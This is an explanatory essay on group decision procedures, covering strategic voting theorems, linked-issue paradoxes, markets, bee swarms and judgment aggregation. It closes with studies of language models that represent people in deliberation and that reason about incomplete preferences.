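In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting rules can hardly avoid sometimes rewarding members who misreport their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, involve no chance and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, a member can in some situation get a result she prefers by submitting a ranking that isn't her own, unless the rule always gives one particular member her favourite among the options that can win. The theorem doesn't show how often these situations arise or how easily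 voters can spot them. Strategic voting in an instant runoff, for instance, can be very hard to work out.

Nadia needs an explicit preference to vote this way, because she has to use her ranking of all three options as a premise, together with her beliefs about how the others will vote. An honest voter only has to pick the better of two options each time, so an encoded value for each option would be enough.

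When members' preferences have a suitable structure, some procedures avoid both cycles and strategic voting. Suppose the three members have to agree on a monthly contribution to the courtyard fund. Their favourite amounts are €10, €20 and €60, and each likes an amount less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. If each names a favourite and they adopt the middle one, they pay €20. The member who wants €10 can't lower the result by naming €0, and the member who wants €60 can't raise it by naming €100. Nobody gains by lying, and nobody has to state a ranking. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, single-peaked preferences also reduce the information an instant runoff needs from each voter to the order of log m bits, where m is the number of options, which is the same order as for a single vote.

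### Separate votes on linked issues

Suppose the cooperative now finds enough money for all three projects and holds a separate yes-or-no vote on each. Nadia, Omar and Petra each want the two projects they ranked highest, but they all think building all three would ruin the courtyard by leaving no open space.

| | Playground | Garden | Shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | yes | yes | no |
| Petra | yes | no | yes |
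| Omar | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Three voters decide three proposals by a separate majority vote on each. Their ballots are YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y is yes and N is no, so the result is YYY. None of them chose this combination, and in this example all three like it least. In 1998 Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this kind of result the paradox of multiple elections.

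The ballots contain enough information to avoid this result. Each ballot's three bits identify one of the eight possible combinations, and if the organisers had counted each ballot as a vote for a whole combination, the result would have been a three-way tie with no votes for YYY. Counting each column separately discards that information. But voting on whole combinations works less well when there are many issues, because with ten issues, fifty members could easily vote for fifty different combinations.

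The members could instead vote on one project at a time and announce each result before the next vote. The playground passes with the votes of Nadia and Petra. The garden then passes with the votes of Nadia and Omar, since Omar would rather add the garden than the shed. All three then vote against the shed. Each member still gives only three yes-or-no answers, but can make the last one depend on the earlier results.

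Members who don't want to wait for the result of each vote can state conditional preferences in advance, such as "no shed if we build the playground and the garden". Covering every possible course of the three votes takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 yes-or-no answers from each member, or 7 bits, compared with about 15.3 bits for a ranking of all eight combinations. A CP-net is made up of conditional statements like these, and their number stays manageable as long as each issue depends on few others. The members need explicit preferences here only because somebody else will apply them later, whereas in live votes each member could just respond to the results so far.

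People voting on issues in sequence still have to guess about some of them. Omar has to vote on the playground before he knows what will happen to the garden and the shed. He votes no because he hopes to get both of the others, but if he expected the shed to fail, he might prefer a playground and a garden to a garden alone. The order of the votes can also affect the result, which gives some power to whoever sets it. These problems disappear if everyone's preference on each issue depends only on issues the group has already decided.

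### Markets and swarms

All these procedures require people to state something about what they want, but a group can also decide well without its members' explicit preferences, for example by using a market. Suppose the cooperative has three storage rooms to rent and five members who want one. The most they would pay each month is €50, €40, €30, €20 and €10. The treasurer calls out a price, starting at €1 and rising by €1 at a time, and members drop out when it gets too high. At €21 only three remain. The rooms go to these three, who would pay the most for them, even though the treasurer never learns that one of them would have paid €50.

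Each member only had to decide whether to stay in at the price on offer. A rule such as "never more than €30" is enough for that, and a member could follow it without ranking storage rooms against anything else. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how little traders need by simulating a market in which programs made random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. Together the programs still achieved nearly all the available gains from trade. The market uses an explicit price, but that price isn't any trader's preference.

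One might object that a market doesn't make a collective decision, because each person ends up with something different. The cooperative couldn't use a market to decide the future of its courtyard. Everyone would get the same courtyard, so a member who expected to pay whatever she said it was worth to her would have a reason to understate its value.

A honeybee swarm looking for a new home must choose a single site for the whole colony. Several hundred scouts search for hollow trees and other cavities. A scout that finds one returns and performs a dance that indicates the site's direction and distance, repeating the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it too. Once enough scouts are at one site at the same time, they return and prepare the swarm to fly.

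The biologist Thomas Seeley found that a honeybee scout dances less each time she returns from the same site. Suppose she starts with 90 repetitions for an excellent site or 30 for a mediocre one, and makes 15 fewer on each return. She makes 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 repetitions for the excellent site, but only 30 + 15 = 45 for the mediocre one. A threefold difference in her first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total, and the recruits to the better site then add their own dances. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes, one clearly the best, and the swarms chose it in four of five trials.

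Most scout bees visit only one site, so they have nothing to rank. A scout needs something like an encoded value for the site she has seen, and a signal that depends on that value. The comparison between sites happens through the competition for recruits, and no bee needs to represent the result.

Scouts have two advantages over the cooperative. They assess sites by much the same standard, whereas the cooperative's members have to settle whether a garden matters more than a playground. Scouts also depend on the same colony, so a scout gains nothing by exaggerating a site's quality. If Nadia, Omar and Petra chose the project whose supporter argued longest, each would have a reason to keep arguing.

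### Whether the group needs a record of its own

Unlike a swarm, which makes one decision, a court or committee makes many that have to be consistent with one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss a case, described earlier by legal scholars, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

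| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and denies that the defendant is liable. The circle of preferences over the courtyard has the same structure. If we treat each of the three comparisons, such as "is the playground better than the garden?", as a separate question, the majority's answers conflict with transitivity.

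In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the size of the majority isn't a general solution. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of answers from each member, give every member the same influence, and apply the same rule to each question, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are connected as in the court's case, no such procedure always gives the group complete and consistent answers.

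List and Pettit conclude that a group that wants to act as a single agent can't simply let its view on each question follow the members' views on that question. It also has to keep track of what it has already accepted. Suppose the cooperative votes in January not to raise contributions, in March to build the playground and in June to keep its savings intact. Each motion has a majority, but the cooperative can't pay for the playground without raising contributions or using its savings. Under a procedure Pettit suggests, the members take a provisional vote in June, compare the result with their earlier decisions and, if they conflict, choose which decision to give up.

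This is one of the clearest cases for an explicit record. The cooperative's minutes list each decision separately, so any member can use one as a premise, and the members can overturn one without reopening the rest. Carla could at least try to remember what she drank, but a group whose membership changes may have no one who remembers what happened in January.

However, a group could avoid contradictions by choosing its procedure well. The judges could vote only on whether the contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, then derive the verdict. They would find him liable without a separate vote on liability that could conflict with the first two. This works when a group knows in advance which questions will come up and which of them are basic. The cooperative didn't know in January what it would consider in June, so it would still need to know what it had decided. Deriving the verdict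 also gives Judge 2 a reason to misreport her view. She believes the defendant isn't liable, and she can get that verdict by voting that the contract was invalid.

Another objection is that the members represent the group's decisions and the group itself represents nothing, because it is the members who write the minutes, read them and notice the conflicts. List and Pettit accept that a group can do nothing without its members, but they point out that few or none of the members may hold the group's view. If the judges derive their verdict, for example, the court finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he isn't. To predict what the court will do next, an observer needs to know the court's record as well as the judges' opinions. A group that decides repeatedly needs somebody to keep such a record, whether or not we call it the group's own.

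### Language models that speak for people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could speak for someone who can't attend a meeting. They used records of discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's agreement. The participants then criticised the draft without seeing one another's comments, and the mediator revised it.

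The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in place of the participants. The models read the draft, a participant's opinion on the question, and what that participant had written about other questions. The researchers trained them on data from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others who had discussed different questions.

They defined a good representative as one that leads to a group outcome worth as much to the participants as the outcome they would have reached themselves. The representative doesn't have to use the same words as the person it represents. This fits the earlier ballot example, where a representative in an instant runoff could get the lower half of Omar's ranking wrong without affecting the result, as long as the count never reached it.

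Participants' estimated agreement with the revised statement fell markedly when untrained models wrote the criticisms, but little or not at all when trained models did, even if trained models replaced everyone in the group. A participant's writing on other questions also helped a model predict their criticism much more than background details such as age, income and voting record did.

These results have limits. Jarrett and colleagues used another model to estimate agreement instead of asking the participants. The participants had also written their opinions on each question, so the models never had to work out somebody's views from nothing. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, it made little difference which model had written the replacement, according to a second automated judge, probably because the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that stand out. A poor representative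 can therefore look adequate under an outcome-based definition because the procedure ignores it. Jarrett and colleagues recommend such models for simulating how a procedure would work, not for replacing people in real decisions.

A model that combines people's preferences also has to recognise when they have told it too little. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They gave four models released in 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b) questions about stated preferences. Some questions had an answer that followed from the preferences, while for others the only correct response was that no answer followed.

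Suppose Omar ranks four tools for the shed as drill, saw, hammer, rake. This doesn't determine whether he would rather have the drill and the rake or the saw and the hammer. On such questions, the models recognised at most 20 per cent of the time that there was no answer. They nearly always chose the set with the highest-ranked item, even when that was the only item in the set and the other set had twenty. They rarely said they were making an assumption. When one set was better item by item, they were almost always right.

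The models also had to count how many people prefer one item to another. With complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 was right every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90 per cent of the time. When some people had ranked only part of the list, these figures fell to 40 and 10 per cent. In most of their wrong answers, the two models counted everyone who had listed the first item but not the second as preferring the first. This assumption is defensible, since many elections rank unlisted candidates below listed ones, and Hosseini and colleagues treat unlisted items as unacceptable in another part of their study. Their results for sets of items are stronger evidence, because no such convention settles those questions.

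Adding "not enough information to decide" to the answer options helped, but it also caused new errors. In one test, the models saw a list of comparisons and had to say whether a chain of them connected two items. Without the extra option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised when no chain connected the items. With it, the model nearly always did, but its accuracy on questions where a long chain existed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

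Hosseini and colleagues also let the models write and run programs. When the preferences determined an answer, this eliminated the errors caused by long lists. When the preferences did not determine which of two sets was better, every answer was wrong, because the models wrote their assumptions into the programs. A cooperative that used such a program to combine incomplete rankings would therefore have to decide for itself how to treat the gaps, and state that rule along with the preferences.
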